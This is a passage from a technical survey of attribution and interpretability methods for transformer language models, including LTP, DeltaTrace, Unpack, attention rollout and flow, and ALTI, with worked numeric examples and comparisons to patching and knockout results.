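*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) works forward through the network instead. It splits the hidden states into parts, for example one per input token, and runs the forward pass on each part separately, with the attention weights and MLP activations fixed at their values from the original run. Each head copies every part with the same weights, and the method divides each MLP activation among the parts. *DePass* describes the decomposition as lossless, meaning that the parts still add up to the original hidden state.

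The original three-token model, with constant attention weights and inputs (1, 2, 1), shows what this produces:

| Part | In h₁ | In h₂ | In h₃ | In the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From x₁ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| From x₂ | 0 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| From x₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Sum | 1 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 3.7 |

The last column matches the scores that the backward recursion gave earlier. This is true of any linear graph. Let M₁ and M₂ be the matrices of two layers, e a token's part and u the unembedding vector. Then

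uᵀ(M₂(M₁e)) = ((uᵀM₂)M₁)e.

On the left side, we carry the part up through the layers and compare it with u at the end, while on the right side, we carry u down through the layers and compare it with the part at the bottom. Both sides give the same number because matrix multiplication is associative.

The right side takes less computation when there are many parts. The left side has to pass each part e through the layers separately. The right side computes the vector uᵀM₂M₁ once, because it doesn't depend on e, and then needs only one dot product per part. Backpropagation runs backward for the same reason.

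Forward propagation is better when there are few parts and many outputs. Once a token's part has reached the final layer, its dot product with each candidate token's unembedding vector gives its contribution to that candidate. Forward propagation also shows what each hidden state consists of. LTP needs a new backward pass for each target, although a contrast between two tokens, like those that Tan and colleagues explained with LRP, needs only one pass.

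In a real transformer, the two methods give different scores. DePass keeps attention weights fixed, so it gives a token no credit for changing them, whereas LTP gives that credit through its query and key routes. The scores would agree only if LTP gave the query and key routes no weight and both methods divided the MLP activations in the same way.

### Scoring heads and neurons

Sending the output direction backward saves the most computation when there are many components to score. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads and 48 MLP blocks with 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 neurons in total. Yan and colleagues' smaller count of 76,800 corresponds to 1,600 per block, the width of the residual stream. With all the neurons included, a ten-token prompt has about 3.1 million combinations of component and position. Patching needs a run for each combination, while LTP needs one forward pass, one backward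 pass and a dot product of 1,600-entry vectors for each combination. The dot products take about 4.9 billion multiplications, about a third of the work of running the model once on the prompt.

The two directions also need different amounts of memory. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens and each hidden state has 4,096 entries at two bytes each. A forward decomposition that splits each hidden state into one part per token fills about 8 gigabytes for a single layer, or half that if the program skips the parts that the attention mask makes zero. A backward pass holds one target vector per position, which takes about 8 megabytes, plus the activations saved from the forward pass.

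Jantsch and colleagues found LTP more faithful and more efficient than earlier methods on standard tasks, for components and input tokens alike. Component scores need the query route because some important heads in the name task act only by steering the name movers away from "John".

LTP recovers only part of that steering, as a small example shows. Suppose a name mover reads two positions whose values add 2 and −2 to the margin between "Mary" and "John". Without steering, both attention scores are 0, so the two values cancel and the margin is 0. A steering head lowers the score of "John" to −1, which changes the attention weights to 0.731 and 0.269 and raises the margin to 0.92. Removing either head returns the margin to 0, so each has an effect of 0.92. LTP gives the name mover the full 0.92 because its output goes straight to the logits. For the steering head, the softmax rule gives 0.79,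 which a query weight of 0.25 reduces to 0.20. This is better than a method that freezes attention, which would give the steering head 0, but LTP still scores the name mover nearly five times as high as a head with the same effect.

LTP also needs no second prompt, so it is easier than patching to apply to ordinary text. In effect, it compares each component's output with zero. A head that writes the same vector on every prompt can therefore get a high score, even though patching in its output from another prompt would change nothing.

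### Where the mixing weights come from

The trained parameters and the prompt determine everything in the recursion except the mixing weights. Jantsch and colleagues set these to 0.5 by default and tested how sensitive the results are to this choice. Such a test can show whether average performance on a benchmark depends on the weights, but not which setting is right for a particular prediction. In the one-neuron example, changing from 0.5 to 0.7 reversed the ranking of the tokens.

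Requiring conservation doesn't identify the right setting either. In the MLP, every value of λ conserves the total. In attention, the setting that conserves it exactly puts all the weight on the value route, so steering gets no credit by definition.

Symmetry allows more than one way to divide credit among a head's queries, keys and values. Splitting credit equally between attention weights and values, and then splitting the weights' share equally between queries and keys, gives values 0.5 and queries and keys 0.25 each. Treating the three inputs alike gives each one third, the split Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) chose in *Every Component Is a Lookup*. The difference comes from the order in which a program groups the factors, the same problem that *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* raised against AttnLRP.

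The best setting also seems to vary from one model to another. *A Close Look* compared CP-LRP with AttnLRP on a grammar task, in which the model chooses a verb form and the attribution should point to the verb's subject. The measure was the reciprocal of the subject's rank among the tokens, averaged over sentences, so 1 would mean that the subject always came first:

| Model | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
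| GPT-2 small | 0.706 | 0.634 |
| BERT-base | 0.637 | 0.705 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.533 | 0.814 |

The paper does not establish why. Llama's MLPs are gated and GPT-2's are not, so the rule for products applies in more places in Llama, but BERT's MLPs are not gated either and AttnLRP still works better there. The best rule may also vary between layers of the same model. In BERT, the gains from freezing attention came in the middle and later layers, and *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* found that splitting credit between attention weights and values can work better in the early layers.

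One could tune LTP's mixing weights for each model and layer, but only with examples whose correct attributions are known. *A Close Look* points out that ordinary use provides no such ground truth for tuning integrated gradients, whose baseline and number of steps are also free settings, and the same is true for LTP. An LTP score can therefore be interpreted only alongside the weights used to compute it, and a ranking that holds at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 deserves more trust than one computed only at the default.

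### Letting a second run decide

A later backward method removes the free weights by running the model twice. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the tokens it scores with end-of-sequence markers in the second run, then splits the resulting change in the log-probability of a fixed response among those tokens. Like LTP, it sends slopes back to the embeddings and finishes with a dot product, here between the slope vector and the change in the token's embedding. Each slope is a secant, which is the change in an operation's output between the two runs divided by the change in its input.

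For a product y = u · s, the change between the runs is

Δy = (mean of s) · Δu + (mean of u) · Δs.

This holds exactly because averaging over the two runs splits the interaction term Δu · Δs equally. In the neuron above, with s = SiLU(g), if the second run removes only what token B supplied, the up value falls from 3 to 2 and s falls from 0.731 to 0.110. The up route gets 0.42 × 1 = 0.42 and the gate route gets 2.5 × 0.621 = 1.55, which add up to 1.97, the leave-one-out effect of token B. The split between the routes depends on the two runs being compared. It is about 21% to 79% here, and about 78% to 22% if the second run removes token A instead.

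When the second run removes both tokens, the up and gate values both fall to zero, and the rule gives each route exactly half. The secant slope of SiLU from 0 to 1 is also the ratio r that LTP uses. LTP's default MLP step is therefore a special case of this rule, where the neuron receives no input in the reference run.

The secant also corrects the underestimate caused by a saturated softmax. In the saturated head discussed earlier, a token's effect was 0.493, but the local derivative recovered only 0.033. The secant slope is the effect divided by the change in score, 0.493/5 ≈ 0.099, so multiplying it by the score change of 5 recovers the full effect.

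Liang and colleagues' DeltaTrace needs two forward passes and one backward pass, so the number of passes still doesn't grow with the number of tokens. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, they deleted tokens in order of their scores and measured how quickly the response's probability fell. It fell faster with DeltaTrace's order than with AttnLRP's on 12 of 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks. Some choice of weights remains, because splitting the interaction equally is a convention. The scores also now depend on what the second run puts in place of the missing tokens.

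## Unpack: dividing credit among the parts that built each hidden state

Unpack divides the credit a hidden state has received among the components that wrote that state. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in May 2026. They treat attention heads and MLP blocks as the same operation, a lookup that selects from stored values, so one procedure can carry credit through both. The scores are limited, though, because in their experiments some components received high credit on every prompt, whether or not it contained the task under study.

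### Attention and MLPs as lookups

The view of an MLP as a memory goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). Each neuron has a key, which it compares with the hidden state, and a value, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. Leaving out bias terms, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the block's output as

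MLP(x) = Σ φ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ,

where φ is the activation function and the sum runs over the neurons. An attention head also adds up stored values, with attention weights in place of activations. But a head's weights must add up to 1, while an MLP can activate many neurons strongly or none. The stored entries also have different origins. An MLP's keys and values are trained weights that stay the same on every prompt, so credit can only continue downward through the hidden state that serves as the query. A head computes its keys and values from the current hidden states, so credit can continue through all three.

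### From the logit to the embeddings

The credit starts at the logit of the target token. Each component starts with its direct contribution to that logit. From there, the credit moves down in two stages:

1. A component passes its credit to the entries it selected, which are positions for a head and neurons for an MLP.
2. Each entry passes its credit to the earlier components that wrote the hidden states behind it.

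The two stages repeat until the credit reaches the embeddings. For a head, the second stage has three branches (key, query and value), and Unpack gives each a third of the head's credit.

Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of "Mary", with 2.4 coming from the value at "Mary" and 0.6 from the value at another position. The first stage credits the two entries with those amounts. The second stage splits the 2.4 equally among the query, key and value branches, so each gets 0.8. If an early MLP wrote three quarters of what the value depends on and the embedding supplied the rest, the MLP gets 0.6 from the value branch and the embedding gets 0.2. The key and value are both at "Mary" and the query is at the last position, so "Mary" gets 1.6 of the 2.4 and the last token gets 0.8.

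Equal branches can misplace credit if the query has no real influence. In the original three-token model, the attention weights are constant, so each token acts only through the values. Applying the equal split anyway gives:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| Equal split among three branches | 0.58 | 1.41 | 1.71 | 3.7 |

h₂ supplies 1.5 to the output, and the split leaves 1.0 of this at position 2 and sends 0.5 to position 3 for supplying the query. The same thing happens one layer down, so x₃ ends up with more credit than x₂, although removing x₂ has nearly twice the effect of removing x₃. The total is still correct, so checking conservation would not reveal the problem.

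### Contributions that nearly cancel

As in LRP, dividing credit in proportion to signed contributions produces extreme shares when the contributions nearly cancel. Suppose two components contribute +1.0 and −0.9 to a quantity with a credit of 1. Their sum is 0.1, so dividing each contribution by it gives shares of 10 and −9. If the same cancellation occurs at the next two steps, the larger share grows to 1,000.

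*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) found that, in an image classifier, such shares inflated the scores of pixels that mattered little. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) points out that the older remedies either break conservation or discard the signs.

Unpack puts a floor under the denominator, with a parameter β set to 0.8. What such a floor does depends on the quantity that β multiplies. Two possible forms would treat the example as follows:

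| Denominator | Share of +1.0 | Share of −0.9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum, 0.1 | 10 | −9 | 1 |
| 0.8 × the largest contribution = 0.8 | 1.25 | −1.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 × the sum of absolute contributions = 1.52 | 0.66 | −0.59 | 0.07 |

Either floor stops the explosion and keeps the signs, but most of the credit disappears. Using a floor also changes how components rank across hidden states, because components that wrote to a state with heavy cancellation lose more credit than those that wrote to a state without it.

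Heavy cancellation is normal in transformers. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured direct contributions to the predicted token's logit in 18 models. The contributions that opposed the token were typically seven times as large as the net. In the main model, which has the architecture of GPT-2 small, 53 units accounted for 90% of a typical prediction when the denominator was the net contribution. With the sum of absolute contributions as the denominator, the count rose to 23,971. (The units were neurons and single channels of attention heads.)

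At a ratio of seven to one, a floor based on the sum of absolute contributions would pass on only about 8% of the credit. The floor would take effect whenever the opposing contributions exceeded an eighth of the net, so it would affect nearly every score instead of only rare accidents.

### Agreement with knockouts

Chen and colleagues compared Unpack with AttnLRP, CP-LRP and Information Flow Routes by removing tokens. They also knocked out components and compared the effects with Unpack's interaction scores, which describe how strongly components act on one another. The rank correlations between the scores and the effects ranged from 0.72 to 0.96 across Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

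This agreement is much better than direct contributions alone achieved in another test. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, studied two 8-billion-parameter reward models, which rate a response with a single number instead of predicting a token. Nadaf compared the size of each block's direct contribution to the rating with the effect of patching that block, across 64 attention and MLP blocks. The average rank correlations were −0.256 and −0.027.

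In one example, the last MLP had the largest contribution, 5.60, but almost no patching effect. The first MLP had an unremarkable contribution, but patching it changed the rating by 30.31. Each correlation came from a single pair of responses, so the exact values mean little, but the pattern makes sense because direct contributions leave out the indirect paths that a backward recursion includes. This omission probably accounts for much of the difference between the two results, although the models and tests also differ.

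Matching the order of knockout effects is easier than matching their sizes. When Oskin removed the top 4, 16 or 64 units, the target logit fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their contributions. Later components compensate for part of the loss, and so does normalisation. Removing a head usually shrinks the hidden state, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number, which amplifies what remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* estimates that this accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. If all the effects shrank by about half, the rank correlation would stay the same, but every score would be about twice the actual effect.

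The knockout results come from Pythia models, so they don't test how well Unpack handles links from attention heads to the MLP in the same layer. In Pythia, the heads and the MLP of a layer read the same hidden state, so the MLP cannot use those heads' output. Oskin left Pythia out for this reason. GPT-2 and most current models run the heads first and then the MLP, which links every head to the MLP in its own layer.

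### Routes in the name task

Chen and colleagues also compared the routes that Unpack recovers in GPT-2 small with the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by patching. In that circuit, duplicate-token heads detect the second "John", and four steering heads in layers 7 and 8 pass the signal to the name movers in layers 9 and 10.

They looked separately at the credit given to the repeated name. This is a hard case for a token score because the second "John" acts by steering attention. Unpack can credit it for this through the query branch.

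The repeated name also carries more than one kind of information. Wang and colleagues changed the names and their order separately and patched the outputs of the four steering heads. They could approximate the resulting margin between "Mary" and "John" as

margin ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T.

P is 1 if the heads have the original signal about where "John" first occurred and −1 if that signal is reversed. T is 1 for the original signal about which name it was, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. With both signals intact, the formula gives a margin of 3.30, close to the measured 3.55. With only the position signal reversed, it gives −1.32, compared with a measured −0.99.

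The steering therefore depends more on where the name first occurred than on which name it is. A token score adds the two signals together. Because the position signal depends on both occurrences of "John", a method also has to split that signal's credit between them, so the repetition may have mattered a lot even if the second occurrence gets only a moderate score.

### High credit in layer 0

The most important result of the circuit comparison is that components in layer 0 received high credit on every prompt, including those from which Chen and colleagues had removed the task. The components that patching had shown to play a causal role lost credit on those prompts. High credit on a task prompt therefore doesn't by itself show that a component helps the model do the task.

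There are at least two ways for a layer-0 component to earn such credit, and they have different causal meanings.

The first is to do work that every prediction needs. In GPT-2 small, the MLP in layer 0 acts almost like a second embedding table. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that deleting the raw token embedding from the residual stream just after this block slightly lowered the model's average loss, from 3.047 to 3.044. Later layers thus rely mostly on the block's output to identify each token, and credit traced back to the embeddings has to pass through it. That credit reflects a real causal effect, since the model switched to ranking "John" above "Mary" when Wang and colleagues knocked out the block. But the block would be just as necessary in a sentence with no repeated name.

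This may also explain why credit scores can agree closely with knockouts even when some components get high credit on every prompt. Knocking out a component also removes any general function it serves, so a generic component can rank high on both measures. To isolate the component's role in the task, the experimenter has to replace its output with its output on a similar prompt that doesn't involve the task.

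The second way is to write something that later components remove. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes such a head in layer 0 of a four-layer model. Six heads in layer 2 together erased about 91% of its output. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the layer-0 head appeared to favour "bottom" over "top". Replacing the head's input with unrelated text did not change this apparent contribution, on this prompt or three others, so the head wasn't using the prompt to find the answer.

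A recursion that follows every path should subtract the part of a head's output that later heads erase. If the layer-0 head writes 1 unit toward the logit and later heads remove 0.91, it should keep 0.09 units of credit. Equal branch weights can prevent this. The erasing heads read the layer-0 head's output mostly through their values, but the value branch returns only a third of their negative credit, about 0.30. Unless the key and query branches return some of the rest, the layer-0 head keeps 0.70, nearly eight times the 0.09 that survives. Whether this happens in GPT-2 small is an open question, but the calculation shows that the branch weights could themselves produce generic credit at the bottom of a network.

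Ignoring layer 0 altogether would miss two of the three duplicate-token heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues describe.

### Comparing credit with a control prompt

A matched control prompt keeps the form of the original but removes the task. Wang and colleagues used three different names in their controls for the name task, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". The model still processes names, a store and a gift, and still predicts a name at the end, but no name repeats, so it can't find the answer by eliminating the repeated one.

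Suppose two components have these credits:

| | Task prompt | Control prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-0 MLP | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Steering head | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The raw credits rank the MLP first, but the difference identifies the steering head as the component that responds to the repetition.

Another method also credits generic components, so the pattern is not peculiar to Unpack's rules. Ferrando and Voita found heads that were in the recovered routes on nearly every name prompt but not in the patching circuit. Comparing the results with control prompts removed these heads. *The Same But Different* (2024), which applied Ferrando and Voita's method to multilingual models, notes that the method tends to find more generic components and larger circuits than path patching.

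Subtracting a control can also hide components that the task needs. Ferrando and Voita found that heads that read the previous token were important on both the task and control prompts, so the comparison classes them as generic. Yet patching shows that two such heads help GPT-2 small detect the repeated name. They read the previous token whether or not a name repeats, but their output helps with the task only when one does. Subtraction compares how much credit a head gets on each prompt, whereas patching replaces the head's output.

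Some tasks have no good control prompt because every similar prompt still requires the model to do the task. For example, given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model has to continue with a number above 32. Earlier researchers used a start year ending in 01 as the control. Ferrando and Voita found that this control barely changed which heads mattered, and pointed out that the model still has to find a number above 01. With a year ending in 00, the heads responsible for the comparison became less important.

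Unlike that task, recalling a fact has no obvious boundary case. Replacing "The Space Needle" with "The Louvre" gives the model a different fact to recall, while replacing it with a meaningless name also changes how the model processes the subject. In ordinary text, a prediction may depend on grammar, topic and memory together, so it isn't even clear what the control should remove.

A poor control can make the analysis fail. *CircuitSteer* (2026) tested different contrast prompts in a search for features that make Gemma 2 2B agree with the user in multiple-choice questions. When the contrast was unrelated text without the multiple-choice format, the resulting features had no effect on the behaviour. On a toxicity task, unrelated text led to quite different circuits, but steering the model with them gave similar results.

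*MIB* (2025), which introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, states that the choice of counterfactual input largely defines the task. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) finds that small changes in method can substantially change a circuit's score, and draws a similar conclusion about ablations.

Even with matched prompts, the result may not be specific to the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, using pairs of prompts with different answers. For circuits found with integrated gradients, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. For those found with RelP, the gap was 5.4 points. The circuits consisted of whole heads and MLP blocks, and they shared many of the MLP blocks.

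Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to each task, but the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. Part of the overlap in Unpack's credit may therefore come from scoring an entire MLP block as one component when different neurons within it serve different tasks.

### Branch weights and the floor

Chen and colleagues checked how stable their results were under different settings of the method. This matters because neither the equal split nor β = 0.8 follows from the model's equations. If a small change in β sharply changed a ranking, the ranking would reflect the setting more than the network. Stability rules out that problem, but a result can also be stable because the same generic components dominate under every setting.

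The circuit allows a more direct check of the equal split, and different heads in it depend on different branches. Wang and colleagues found that the steering heads act on the name movers through the name movers' queries. The steering heads receive the signal about the repeated name mostly through their values, and patching their queries had no significant direct effect. The induction heads, which provide a second way to detect the repetition, depend on earlier heads through their keys. Equal thirds therefore don't describe any of these three groups, though they are a reasonable default when nothing is known about a head.

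The equal split can still be a valid way to divide contributions. A name mover head cannot copy "Mary" without the value at "Mary". That value hardly changes between the task and its control, while the query changes a great deal. An equal split credits both because the output depends on both, whereas patching with a control measures only what differs between the prompts. Patching each head's three branches separately would give task-specific weights, but unlike a single backward sweep, it would require a control prompt and new runs for every head.

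## Attention weights as link weights: rollout, attention flow and RIFT

Unpack needs a rule for its branch weights, but attention weights come directly from the model. The weights a head uses to read for one position are never negative and add up to 1, so several methods treat them as shares of influence and use them as link weights to trace a prediction back to the tokens. One forward pass supplies all the weights, so these methods need little compute. However, an attention weight describes only where a head reads, not what it copies or whether the copied information supports the answer.

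### Rollout and attention flow

Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema introduced two such methods, attention rollout and attention flow, in 2020. Both begin by averaging the attention weights of all the heads in a layer. (AT2, a later method, learns a coefficient for each head instead.) The averages form a matrix A, whose row i holds the weights with which position i reads every position. To represent the residual stream, they mix A equally with the identity matrix I, which links each position only to itself:

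R = ½ A + ½ I.

Rollout multiplies these matrices across all the layers, and the last row of the product contains the token scores. Each score is the usual sum over paths, with the entries of R as link weights.

Take three tokens and two layers. In the first layer, position 2 reads position 1 and itself equally, while position 3 reads positions 1, 2 and 3 with weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. In the second layer, position 3 reads position 1 with a weight of 0.4 and position 2 with 0.6. After mixing with the identity matrix, the paths to the output at position 3 are:

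| Path | Link weights | Product | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ → h₁ → output | 1, 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.20 |
| x₁ → h₂ → output | 0.25, 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.25 |
| x₁ → h₃ → output | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.30 |
| x₂ → h₂ → output | 0.75, 0.3 | 0.225 | 0.30 |
| x₂ → h₃ → output | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.10 |
| x₃ → h₃ → output | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.50 |

Rollout adds up the products, which gives the tokens 0.425, 0.275 and 0.300. These scores always total 1, because every row of R does.

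Attention flow treats the links as pipes and the link weights as their capacities. A token's score is the maximum flow that can pass from it to the output, where every hidden state in between must pass on exactly what it receives. A path can carry no more than its weakest link. In this example, no two of a token's paths share a link, so we can add up the weights of their weakest links to get scores of 0.75, 0.40 and 0.50. In deeper networks, paths do share links, and finding the maximum flow takes a dedicated algorithm. Abnar and Zuidema found that attention flow correlates better with gradient scores than raw attention weights do, according to *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (2021). But researchers seldom use it because it takes a lot of computation, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024).

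*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) offered a theoretical reason to prefer attention flow. A Shapley value is what a player adds to a group's payoff, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argued that attention flows are Shapley values if the players are tokens in one layer and the payoff is the total flow, whereas rollout scores and leave-one-out effects generally can't be. Their proof assumes that blocking one token leaves the flow from the others unchanged.

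Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, showed that this assumption fails. Suppose two tokens each have a pipe of capacity 0.5 to the same hidden state, and the pipe out of that state also has a capacity of 0.5. Either token alone can send 0.5, but the two together can still send only 0.5. Their Shapley values are 0.25 each, yet a single run of the flow algorithm may credit one token with the full 0.5. Metzger and colleagues instead compute a separate flow for every token and define the payoff as the sum of these flows. The resulting scores are Shapley values, though only trivially, as they acknowledge. This guarantee also applies only to flow through a graph of attention weights, not to the model's output.

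### The dispute over attention weights

Before either method appeared, researchers disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and then apply one attention layer. They argued that weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction.

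Neither condition held reliably. On IMDB film reviews, the rank correlation of attention weights averaged about 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out effects. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste", but its prediction stayed the same when Jain and Wallace substituted weights that favoured "was".

The correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 in a simpler network, where each hidden state came from only one word. In the recurrent network, the hidden state at "waste" also contained information about the surrounding words, so a high weight on that state was not the same as a high weight on the word. Transformers have the same problem because they mix information across positions in every layer, and rollout and attention flow try to undo that mixing.

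Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace had chosen alternative weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Learned weights also barely helped on some of Jain and Wallace's datasets. On one set of news articles, models scored 0.964 with learned weights and 0.960 with equal weights on all words.

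Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the learned weights to a simple network that processed each word separately. On a task of detecting diabetes from hospital records, the network scored 0.753 with the learned weights and 0.404 with equal weights. It scored 0.503 with weights from a model trained to make similar predictions using different attention weights. The learned weights therefore contain information about which words are useful. This does not show that they measure each word's effect, and the poor correlations are still evidence against that.

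### Weighting attention by what it copies

A head's output is a sum of terms αf(x), one for each position, where α is the attention weight on the position and f(x) is the position's vector x, transformed by the head's value and output matrices. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring the length of the whole term, ‖αf(x)‖, rather than α alone.

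The difference is largest for tokens that receive a lot of attention but give the head little to copy. In BERT, the separator token between two passages gets very large attention weights, but Kobayashi and colleagues found that it contributes little to the heads' outputs. Across heads and texts, the rank correlation between the separator's attention weight and the length of its vector was −0.69, so the two largely cancel when multiplied.

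Generative models do something similar with the first token of a prompt, which often serves as an attention sink, meaning that many heads attend to it regardless of its content. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, studied five models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families and found that the first token's value vectors were typically 3 to 10 times shorter than the others in the same head. If a head gives the first token a weight of 0.8 and another token 0.2, and their value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 1, the weighted vectors have lengths of 0.08 and 0.20. The first token's share is then 29% when measured by these lengths, compared with 80% by attention weight.

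*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, however, that a sink with a long value vector can dominate the head's output at many positions. Measuring the vector's length detects these sinks, whereas automatically discounting the first token would miss them.

Length still leaves out direction. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) introduced a method called ALTI, which compares each term with the sum it helps to form. If a hidden state y is the sum of vectors z₁, z₂ and so on, then

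proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖y − z‖, 0),

where ‖ ‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. A vector's share is its proximity divided by the total proximity. For example, (3, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, 0) add up to (2, 2):

| Vector | Share by length | Proximity | Share by ALTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 50% | 1 | 33% |
| (0, 2) | 33% | 2 | 67% |
| (−1, 0) | 17% | 0 | 0% |

The third vector opposes the sum and gets a share of zero. ALTI avoids the very large shares that LRP produces when contributions nearly cancel, but it can't show that a vector opposes the sum, because its shares are never negative. To get token scores, ALTI multiplies the shares through the layers, as rollout does with attention weights.

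### From hidden states to a particular answer

Rollout and ALTI describe how the model built its final hidden state. Neither uses the token the model predicted, so they would give the same explanation for "Mary" as for "John".

ALTI-Logit adds the answer at the top of the calculation. *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?* (2024), which used it to study how translation models handle ambiguous pronouns, explains that it tracks contributions to the logit back to the input and uses ALTI for the mixing in between. It begins with the amount that each head adds to the answer's logit from each position it reads. For head h in layer l, reading position j, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* gives this amount as

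contribution = α · (f(xⱼ) · u),

where u is the answer's unembedding vector. The hidden state at position j already mixes several tokens, so ALTI's shares then divide the contribution among them. In the original three-token model, this splits h₂'s contribution between x₁ and x₂ exactly as the linear calculation did.

ALTI-Logit can thus give a head's contribution a negative sign if it opposes the answer. But the shares it uses to trace that contribution back to the input tokens are the same for every answer. If "Needle" makes up most of a hidden state but the part that promotes "Seattle" comes from "Space", ALTI-Logit still gives most of the credit to "Needle".

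Information Flow Routes, the method of Ferrando and Voita, uses ALTI's shares but returns to an explanation that doesn't depend on the answer. It starts at the final hidden state and keeps each link into it whose share exceeds a threshold, such as 0.04. It then repeats this step at every hidden state it reaches, which produces a small graph of the main routes. On 50 prompts from the name task, this took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search based on patching.

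Since the formula contains no target token, a head that promotes "Mary" and one that promotes "John" can have equally strong links. But ignoring the answer also lets Information Flow Routes include the signal from the steering heads in the name task, as part of the hidden state at the last position, whatever the model uses it for afterwards. A method that traces only copied values to the logit gives those heads no credit. Tests of how well the scores predict the effects of removing tokens have given conflicting results.

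### Why adding up all paths favours early tokens

Apart from ALTI-Logit's first step, where a head's contribution to the logit can be negative, these methods use link weights that are zero or positive. Adding another path to a token's total can then never lower it. In a decoder, early tokens have far more paths. From a token d positions before the last one, the number of paths through L layers is the binomial coefficient C(d + L − 1, L − 1), counting one link for each pair of positions in a layer. With 32 layers, this gives:

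| Distance from the last token | Number of paths |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 528 |
| 10 | 1.1 billion |
| 99 | nearly 10³⁰ |

The count alone doesn't settle the matter, because attention weights shrink when a position has more positions to read. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, worked out the total for a model in which every position reads itself and all earlier positions equally. This is roughly how an untrained transformer behaves. With three tokens, the formulas give:

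| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only, 1 layer | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Attention only, 3 layers | 0.787 | 0.176 | 0.037 |
| Attention only, 10 layers | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.00002 |
| Half residual stream, 3 layers | 0.453 | 0.251 | 0.296 |
| Half residual stream, 10 layers | 0.905 | 0.078 | 0.017 |

The words play no part in any of these numbers. After ten layers, the first token takes almost everything simply because it comes first. For long prompts without a residual stream, Chowdhury derived the density of influence at relative position x, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, as

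(ln(1/x))^(L−1) / (L − 1)!.

It is flat for one layer, but with more layers it rises steeply toward the start.

The tendency remains in trained attention, which isn't uniform. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the product of attention matrices converges on the first token as layers are added, regardless of the text. The proof relies on softmax never making an allowed attention weight exactly zero, and it leaves out the residual stream. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, showed that giving the residual stream a fixed share, such as rollout's one half, only delays this convergence.

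They also compared rollout with measured influence in ten models with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters. They averaged the gradient at each position over 1,000 prompts of 256 tokens, so the resulting profile shows the influence of each position on average and doesn't explain any one prompt. Most profiles were U-shaped, with more influence at the start and end than in the middle. They defined the distance between two profiles as how far the influence would have to move, as a fraction of the prompt's length, to turn one profile into the other. Across all 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance from the measured profile was 0.62 for attention alone and 0.60 for rollout's equal mixture.

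Replacing the fixed half with a measured share reduced the distance to 0.09. Their share for attention in a layer is

λ = (length after + length of update − length before) / (2 × length after),

where "before" and "after" refer to the residual stream on either side of the attention update. If the lengths are 10 before, 2 for the update and 11 after, λ is 3/22, or 0.14. Rollout would give attention 0.5 and move influence away from the last token much too quickly.

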